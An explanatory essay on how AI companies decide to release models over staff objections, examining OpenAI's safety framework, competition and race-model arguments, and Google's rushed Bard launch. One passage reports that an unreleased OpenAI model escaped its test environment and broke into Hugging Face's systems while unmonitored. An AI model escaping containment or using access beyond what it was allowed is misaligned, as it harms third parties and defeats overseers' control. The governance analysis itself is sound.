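# Competitive Pressure and Iterative Deployment as Executives' Reasons for Releasing AI Over Staff Objections

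## How an AI company decides to release a model

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test it and its executives decide whether to launch it, when, and on what terms. Employees sometimes warn that a model should not be released yet, or not in its present form. They may object through a formal review or in a message to a manager. Executives who go ahead anyway usually give one of two reasons. One is competition. They argue that rivals will release their models anyway, so delay would do too much harm to the company or the world. The other is iterative deployment, the idea that a company learns to make later models safer by releasing successive models to the public and studying what happens.

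Competitive pressure and iterative deployment both come up in the arguments over Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 and OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. Judging those arguments requires knowing how a staff warning is supposed to be handled on its way to executives. OpenAI has published its procedure at some length, so it serves as the example here.

### From training to launch

During training, software adjusts billions of numerical settings inside a model, first so that it predicts large amounts of text, then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according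 to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement.

During research, the model has no internet access because it has not finished the safety training and review that a public model needs. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The company considers what employees notice when deciding whether to launch. By launch, many of the people who might object have worked with the model rather than only read its scores.

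Safety evaluations test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen may still refuse to. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI measures ability on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The routine tests are automatic, with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance, because the company now releases models more often. OpenAI supplements them with slower studies, such as expert testing, outside evaluations or trials in a real laboratory. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities.

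In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave before release, which can reveal failures that nobody had thought to write a test for. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, and that the company used weaknesses in early versions to build evaluations for later ones. Red teaming takes skilled people and days of work, while automated tests can be rerun quickly, so a company with a fixed launch date is likely to cut back red teaming first.

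A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI adopted its framework in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it and other companies pledged to publish such documents. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar framework. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High rating means the model would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical rating means the model could create an unprecedented danger, and requires safeguards even during development.

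At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower terms of release. It also considers what rivals' models already make possible. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI's rules let it adjust its own requirements on certain conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the group's recommendation and decides.

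When OpenAI launches one of its most advanced models, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities and safety results. After launch, classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests, block some uses immediately, and human and automated investigators search across accounts for people using the model for cyberattacks or weapons, 日本時事新聞 reports. If a problem is serious, the company can attempt a rollback, withdrawing the model or update and restoring the earlier version. This works only if the model runs on the company's own machines, because the company cannot withdraw files that people have already downloaded.

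### Who may advise, block and overrule

Version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, sets out most of the powers below. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that OpenAI had announced the board committee's power to delay a launch.

| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Report a suspected breach of the framework; ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation | No vote; OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details |
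| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards or narrower terms | Cannot hold up a decision |
| Chief executive or designate | Decide whether to launch; accept the remaining risk | The board may reverse the decision |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions, demand reports, delay a launch | Relies on briefings from company leadership |
| Board of directors | Reverse a decision or order a different course | Acts "where necessary" |

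Nobody below the board can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. OpenAI says explicitly that leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The group commits to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

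There are reasons to let executives overrule the safety group. Somebody has to accept the risk that remains after testing, and a veto would let specialists in catastrophic risk settle questions about customers and benefits that are outside their expertise. Executives might also stop consulting a group that could block them indefinitely. But this arrangement makes the executive's stated reason especially important, because no rule in the framework requires the executive to answer an objection on its merits. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasoning for major releases. It does not promise to disclose when leadership rejects the group's advice, so leadership can overrule the group without the public knowing.

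Outsiders are poorly placed to fill that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how companies use and govern the models internally. The paper recommends giving evaluators access close to an employee's, which the heads of leading companies have recently committed to do. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop and protection for whistleblowers among the gaps to close.

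The procedure is also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had found its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. In the company's November account, the advisory group still reviews decisions and the board committee still oversees them, but some decisions may be made earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, well before they have a product to launch.

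### What employees object to, and what happens next

The mildest objection is that the product gets things wrong too often, as some Google employees complained of Bard. In a more pointed objection, staff identify a specific harm and who is likely to suffer it, such as children, or users in distress who act on a chatbot's advice. OpenAI's framework covers neither kind of problem unless the damage is enormous, and other policies and teams handle less severe cases. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's power to sway what people think, from the framework, saying it did not meet the criteria for severe harm.

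The framework exists to address catastrophic risk. Someone who objects to a release because of such a risk usually cannot point to a past disaster of the same kind. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where it writes that earlier releases teach it about existing risks, but new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Staff may also object that they have had too little time to tell whether a model is safe, as some OpenAI employees did about GPT-4o. An employee can raise this objection without claiming that the model is dangerous. Good test results do little to answer it if the company chose the tests to fit the time available. More time would answer it, and so might a release small enough that an unexpected problem would do little damage. The advisory group can ask for further evaluation, but the framework sets no minimum testing period.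 OpenAI did say in May 2024, the month it launched GPT-4o, that it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches.

Executives can respond to an objection by holding the model back, delaying it, adding safeguards, or overruling the objection. OpenAI did the first three with its Astra models in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and it delayed development by pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and turned to safeguards, choosing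 a broad release with the model's full capabilities open only to a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI attributed its August decision to internal evaluations and expert assessments and did not mention a dissenting employee, so the Astra case is better evidence of the outcomes open to executives than of how they treat dissent. A delay helps only if the company uses the time to work on the problem. OpenAI said it used its two-week delay to harden and red-team its research systems. A safeguard, likewise, may or may not address the objection. Executives overrule an objection when they release the model on the planned date and terms with the concern unresolved.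 The public record of such decisions rests mostly on leaks, lawsuits and company statements, all of which come from people or companies with an interest in how the decisions are portrayed.

### How to recognise an all-purpose override

Some reasons are all-purpose overrides, meaning they would lead a company to release a model regardless of the objection or the facts. Such reasons are flawed because the decision should depend on whether the expected harm a delay would prevent (*H*) exceeds the loss it would cause (*L*). Waiting is worth it when *H* > *L*. A staff objection is evidence about *H*. An appeal to competition is mostly about *L*, but it also bears on *H* if a rival's product would cause much the same harm (the replacement claim). An appeal to iterative deployment adds to *L*, since a delay also postpones the lessons learned from release.

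Suppose that a two-week delay would cost a company $100 million (*C*). If employees fear embarrassing errors that would do $10 million of damage, the company should launch. If they see a one per cent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe that two weeks' work would avert, the expected harm avoided by waiting (*H*) is $2 billion, and the company should wait. The rivals and *C* are the same in both cases. An executive who answers both warnings with "our competitors won't wait" has considered *C* but not *H*, and would launch in both cases, although launching is right only in the first.

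One test of an executive's stated reason for a release is whether it would still justify the launch if the staff's warning had been more serious. The company's other decisions are also evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 despite having many rivals, so competition did not decide every release there. This is weak evidence about 2024, when the company's models were less capable and none had yet caused a serious security breach there.

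One test of an executive's reason for releasing a model is whether it includes a condition for stopping. "We will monitor closely" does not. A usable condition specifies in advance what observation would trigger a stop and who has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's High threshold qualifies on paper, since a model that crosses it stays in the company until the safeguards are good enough. But such a condition works only if someone is watching the model. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, Constantin reported, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

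The Critical threshold had a different weakness. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI later disclosed that Astra might already qualify, paused some of the work, and announced the rewrite of the framework eleven days after the disclosure.

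The realistic alternative to an immediate launch is often a delay of a few weeks or a staged release, which starts with a small group and expands only as results allow. People who defend a launch tend to compare it with never launching, which exaggerates the downside of caution. Testing can help executives choose among these options as well as decide whether to release the model at all. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by GovAI in August 2026, treats evaluations before release as a guide to release conditions and the design of safeguards. OpenAI's framework includes gradual expansion to wider groups of users among its possible safeguards.

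An executive who cites competition should be able to estimate what the company would lose by waiting two weeks, and one who cites iterative deployment should be able to explain what the company would learn from a hundred million users that it would not learn from a thousand. More users can reveal rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a thousand testers who hold a hundred conversations each have only about a one-in-ten chance of encountering it. That is a reason for a larger trial, but it is a reason for a full public launch only if the company and its users could tolerate discovering the failure there.

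## The argument from competition, premise by premise

An executive who cites competition may be making any of four claims. Customers may leave if the company waits. A rival's product may do the harm that staff fear, whatever this company does (the replacement claim). A company that falls behind may lose its influence over the rules and norms for AI. An American company that pauses may let a Chinese one overtake it. These claims depend on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

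When executives have spoken on record about the AI race, they were mostly setting priorities or explaining a strategy. These general remarks do not prove that they overruled a particular warning because of competition.

### Commercial survival

Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, made the commercial argument in an internal email in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. When the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, he argued, the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, and "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". The New York Times saw the email, and Communications Today carried its report.

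Schillace is right only if the first company to launch keeps its lead, a few weeks' delay can determine which company is first, and the company can fix whatever is wrong after launch. The third premise is an estimate of harm, which doesn't depend on rivals and is often what employees dispute. A company can correct a chatbot's mistakes about astronomy in the next update, but an update doesn't help someone who has already acted on dangerous medical advice.

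Economists disagree about how much being first is worth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the usual advantages: the first company can keep its methods secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and acquire scarce hardware, data and researchers. But a later company can copy the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some studies find that the later company's advantages often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues concede that companies have much less reason to cut corners if being first is worth little in AI.

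Google's experience counts against Schillace's prediction. ChatGPT caught the company off guard in 2022, but in December 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that analysts had raved about Google's Gemini 3 model and that its shares had risen about 8 per cent since the model's release. Google had far more money and research talent than most companies, so a start-up could not count on the same recovery. Still, launching a few weeks earlier had not settled who would win. For a particular company, the best evidence is its own sales data, which show how many customers left when a rival launched first and how many came back. If most came back, a delay would cost the company some revenue but would not threaten its survival.

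Executives also invoke the race when they talk about safeguards. In a February 2025 memo to staff working on Gemini, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work) had intensified, and that Google could win if it would "turbocharge" its efforts (Fortune, 2025, citing the New York Times). He also complained that the company's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (IBTimes UK, *Google's AI Army 'Urged' to Work 60-Hour Weeks*). The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* published the whole memo. Brin may well have been right about some of the filters, since a chatbot that refuses harmless questions is a worse product. But telling a useless filter from a necessary one requires looking at what each filter blocks, and the existence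 of rivals does not help with that.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok" and said he did not intend to miss out on chatbots, according to TechSpot. He had also pushed to loosen the chatbots' guardrails, Fortune reported in April 2025, and the company exempted romantic role play from its ban on explicit content. Both accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Journal heard of employees' concerns from people familiar with them. In hundreds of test conversations, it found that the bots would talk sexually with users registered as minors. Meta did not deny this but called the test "manufactured".

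Zuckerberg at first resisted proposals to restrict companion bots to older teenagers, TechSpot reported. After staff lobbied persistently, Meta barred accounts registered to teenagers from bots that other users had created, though its own chatbot stayed open to anyone aged 13 or over. Keeping teenagers out of romantic role play would not have shut Meta out of the chatbot market, even if missing that market might have been a disaster. An executive has to show what the company would lose by making the specific change staff requested, which is often much less than it would lose by staying out of the business.

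### Whether a rival would do the harm anyway

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to the replacement claim in an essay of September 2026. The strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against "the dangers posed by other AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He went further than the replacement claim, because he expected OpenAI's models to reduce the harm that other people's models do. He added that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Pachocki was writing about training, and his argument would justify a public release only if defenders needed the model at the same moment as everyone else. OpenAI could give it to them first, much as it limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group.

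The replacement claim, in its ordinary form, is only that waiting would achieve nothing. For this to be true, a rival must have already released a comparable product or be about to release one before the proposed delay would end. The rival's product must also have the same fault. If staff fear that a chatbot will encourage users in distress, a rival chatbot that handles those users well would not cause the same harm, however similar it is otherwise. The rival's product must also reach the same people, and companion bots inside a social network reach users who might never have looked for one.

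Whether a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway depends partly on the kind of harm. Once one widely available model gives usable instructions for a cyberattack, a second that gives the same instructions adds less harm, because an attacker needs only one source. But when harm grows with the number of users, each new product may add to it by reaching people the others had not. If the rival's model is public, staff can give it the test their own model failed, and the result may quickly refute the executive's claim that it is just as harmful. If it is not public, the executive is guessing about both its release date and its faults.

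Many people would also hold a company responsible for the harm its product causes, even if a rival would have caused the same harm. Leaving this objection out of the arithmetic below favours the executive.

### A four-week delay, worked through

Suppose that a four-week delay costs 12 units, in whatever currency the company uses, and cuts the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The fault would do 500 units of harm. With no rivals, waiting prevents 6 per cent of 500, or 30 units, on average. If rivals would cause a share *r* of that harm anyway, the expected harm avoided by waiting is

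*H* = (0.10 − 0.04) × 500 × (1 − *r*) = 30 × (1 − *r*).

| Share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway (*r*) | Harm avoided by waiting (*H*) | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 12 | Wait |
| 50% | 15 | 12 | Wait |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | Level |
| 80% | 6 | 12 | Release |
| 100% | 0 | 12 | Release |

The executive is right to release if rivals would cause 80 per cent of the harm, but wrong if they would cause half of it. "Our competitors are releasing anyway" is true in both cases, so the company also needs at least a rough estimate of *r* for the fault that staff have described.

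The warning still matters when *r* is 80 per cent. Suppose staff find that the chance of the fault is 30 per cent, and four weeks' work would still reduce it to 4 per cent. Waiting would then prevent 130 units of harm before allowing for rivals and 26 after, which is more than twice the loss from waiting. The answer is independent of what staff report only if *r* is exactly 100 per cent. An executive who assumes that any rival would replace all of the harm is using the replacement claim to override every warning, whatever it says.

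If the 12 units lost by waiting are benefits that users would miss for four weeks, rivals would supply some of those too. A rival whose product is similar enough to do 80 per cent of the harm probably supplies about 80 per cent of the benefit, so the delay would deprive the world of 2.4 units of benefit and prevent 6 units of harm. When rivals replace harm and benefit at the same rate, both shrink in proportion, so the company should still wait, as it should with no rivals. The replacement claim therefore helps the case for release only where the harm is easier to replace than the benefit. If the 12 units are instead the company's own lost profit, the executive is weighing private income against public harm, which is the commercial argument.

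Now suppose that the company bears only a tenth of the harm its product does, through lawsuits, fines and lost business. Waiting saves it at most 3 units and costs it 12, so it will release even if it has no rivals, although the world would be 18 units better off if it waited. For the company to break even by waiting, the harm would have to reach 2,000 units, or the company's share of it would have to rise from 10 per cent to 40.

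Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect this gap in AI. Customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster could cause more damage than a company can pay for. They think established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom mostly because regulation, liability and market pressure make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Where those pressures are weak, an executive may blame the race for a decision the company would have made without it.

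### Influence over rules and norms

A company may also argue that it has to stay among the makers of the most capable models to influence how the industry behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example of such influence in a September 2026 essay, though the essay was about slowing development and did not defend a release. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

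The premise that a place at the frontier brings influence is plausible, since Altman might have paid less attention to a company with no leading model. But Anthropic used its position to adopt a safety practice in public, and doing so did not depend on launching anything by a certain date. People without a product to launch were also influential that month. The chief executives' statements came days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's work at the frontier no doubt helped him.

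To defend a release this way, an executive must show that the company would lose its standing if it delayed by a few weeks, that it will use its influence to make other companies safer, and that this will do more good than the release does harm. The first claim fails if governments and competitors keep listening to companies that have delayed. The second would fail if the company's lobbyists worked against the rules it says it wants. Both claims can be checked, but usually only over several years after the release, so staff have little to test when the decision is made. Competitors also watch what a leading company does, and one that overrules its safety staff to keep its influence sets them an example of doing so before it has used that influence to make them safer.

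### Rivalry with China

Amodei's essay also gives one of the more careful versions of the national argument. He wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted the passage.

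Amodei's premises rule out long delays but permit ones that are short compared with the American lead, which can be measured. If that lead were six months, a four-week delay would use up less than a sixth of it. One company's delay would not shorten the lead at all if another American company were equally advanced. To use these premises against a four-week delay, an executive would have to argue that the lead is about four weeks or less, or that many such delays would add up.

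Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and said that if China were to pull ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Taken literally, the second remark makes the loss from falling behind larger than any harm a release could do, so it would outweigh any objection based on harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of lagging behind a rival could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

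Even a strong case for staying ahead of China is mainly a case for developing models, which is a separate decision from releasing them to the public. A government can use a model that the public cannot, and a company can keep training the next model while it repairs the current one. Release helps indirectly, because revenue pays for research and American businesses gain from using the product, but it also lets Chinese companies study the model. An executive who cites China to justify a launch date needs to explain why those indirect gains cannot wait a month.

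The national argument also depends on knowing how close the rival is, and governments have been badly wrong about that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States favoured speed over safety in building the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A country that is behind also does not always take the risks its rival fears. In the strategic model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

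### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this worry its standard mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

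A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

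*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because ability then decides the winner and a team gains little by skimping.

Information changes the result. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

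| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the first column, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, because cutting safety improves their odds too little to justify the added danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close the second team is and sets its safety level at only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. A leader more than one unit ahead can be completely safe, but two teams drawn at random from this range are less than one unit apart three times in four.

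Ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge in this model. But when enmity is low and skimping makes a large difference to the outcome, as in the last column, teams do better knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that even the result for fierce races depends on an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues had built in, namely that the highest score always wins. They let luck play a part by giving team 1 a probability of winning of

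e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a team's score, e here is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when *m* is 50. Revealing everyone's capability lets some competitors see that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically cut safety. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races.

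Schillace's claim that weeks can determine the long-term winner implies that *m* is very high. Google's recovery suggests that it is lower for chatbots. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled states racing for military technology, so the comparison is loose, but an executive's case for urgency still depends on how high *m* is.

Both models also assume a race with a single finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a company that falls a month behind can catch up. Both models further assume that a disaster hurts the winner as much as everyone else. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm has less reason to be careful than any team in these models.

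### Newer models and an experiment

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, adding firms increases total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This is the most extreme form of the replacement claim, and it is correct within the model.

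In the same model, a cautious company has more power than executives usually admit. If it can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A promise that the company can drop at its next launch would not have this effect.

Under standard investment theory, extreme uncertainty is a reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a game in which each side fears that the other will move first. In such a race, waiting for more information can become a disadvantage. Employees are asking for this kind of wait when they say that testing has been too short.

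People behave somewhat as these theories predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, who each played a company and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end took a prize of 100 units. But players who won or tied could lose all their earnings in a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

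Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the players were not. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among their 338 participants, and the strongest was imitation. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

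These later findings are exploratory and do not establish cause. The players were not executives, and they risked only their own winnings. But if companies imitate one another in the same way, a company's release can be part of why its rivals will not wait. The *r* in the worked example would then be partly caused by the company's own releases, which an executive who treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed overlooks.

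### What a valid race argument supports

If the race is real, the rivals are close and falling behind would be very damaging, the models show that a company may do best to cut some safety, given what its rivals are doing. They also show that every company would prefer that none of them did. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, full enmity, *μ* = 1 and no information, each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and then succeeds half the time. If both agreed to be completely safe, each could expect 0.5. Either team could still gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need some way to check on each other.

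*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay of 2026, argues that even this temptation may disappear when the danger is great enough. Let *W* be the gain from winning the race to superintelligence, *D* the loss if the winner loses control of it, and *q* the probability of that loss of control. If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while pausing is worth nothing either way. Building alone is therefore a bad bet whenever

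*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Above it, each side prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. A treaty would still need inspections to establish that trust, but neither side would want to cheat. One reader objected that the gain from winning might be as large as the loss, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

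In this model, if one side expects the other to build regardless, building is still its best response for any *q* below 1. So a sincere belief that rivals won't stop can justify continuing, but it also makes it very valuable to find out whether they would. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support tools for slowing down together. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

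These arguments are about whether to stay in the race, whereas an executive who overrules a staff warning is usually deciding whether to delay one product by a few weeks. To justify the release on competitive grounds, the executive has to show that this launch would change the company's position and that the company could not recover the time lost to a delay. In the equilibrium of Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams still take some precautions in almost every case, and how many they take depends on the danger. A race can make it rational for a company to accept more risk than it would alone, but the size of the risk still matters.

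The executive should also be able to say how the company tried to get its rivals to wait. It could tell them about the fault, since they may have it too, or announce a delay and say what test would end it. Askell and colleagues stress that an agreement about safety need not limit competition in anything else. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who warns that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Four weeks may be too short to negotiate anything, but a company that has cited the race at every launch for several years has had much more time than that.

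Agreement between rivals works best against dangers that the companies themselves fear. When the harm falls on users or strangers, two companies may both be content to release, and neither has much reason to hold the other back. Askell and colleagues compare this to pollution. In such cases, the race argument supports liability or regulation that applies to every competitor, because companies that must pay for their faults all have a reason to wait. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that companies always want such rules. Curi and colleagues quote his complaint that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. An executive who says that the company would wait if everyone had to, while its lobbyists oppose such a requirement, is helping to preserve the competitive pressure used to justify the release.

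## Google's Bard: a criticised product released as an experiment

Google had built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had kept them from the public. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people told the New York Times, whose report Communications Today carried. It let only a small number of people try a later chatbot, LaMDA. Bard, which Google opened to the public on 21 March 2023, ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. The technology had improved since Meena, but the bigger change was that OpenAI had a hugely popular chatbot and Microsoft had put the same technology into its search engine.

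### Sixteen weeks from ChatGPT to Bard

Google's executives at first defended waiting. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar technology but had more to lose from a mistake, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google (Newsio (2022), carrying a CNBC report). Dean said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur.

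Google abandoned that position within the month. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal alarm over the threat to its search business. Pichai upended many teams' plans, and the company reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. One executive called the effort make or break. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement. Pichai later denied issuing a code red. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he said that he had asked teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably used the phrase "code red" in emails.

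Wired reported in a 2025 retrospective that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the project, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Counting from December 2022, the deadline fell in March 2023, so Google had a date in mind before anyone could have evaluated the product.

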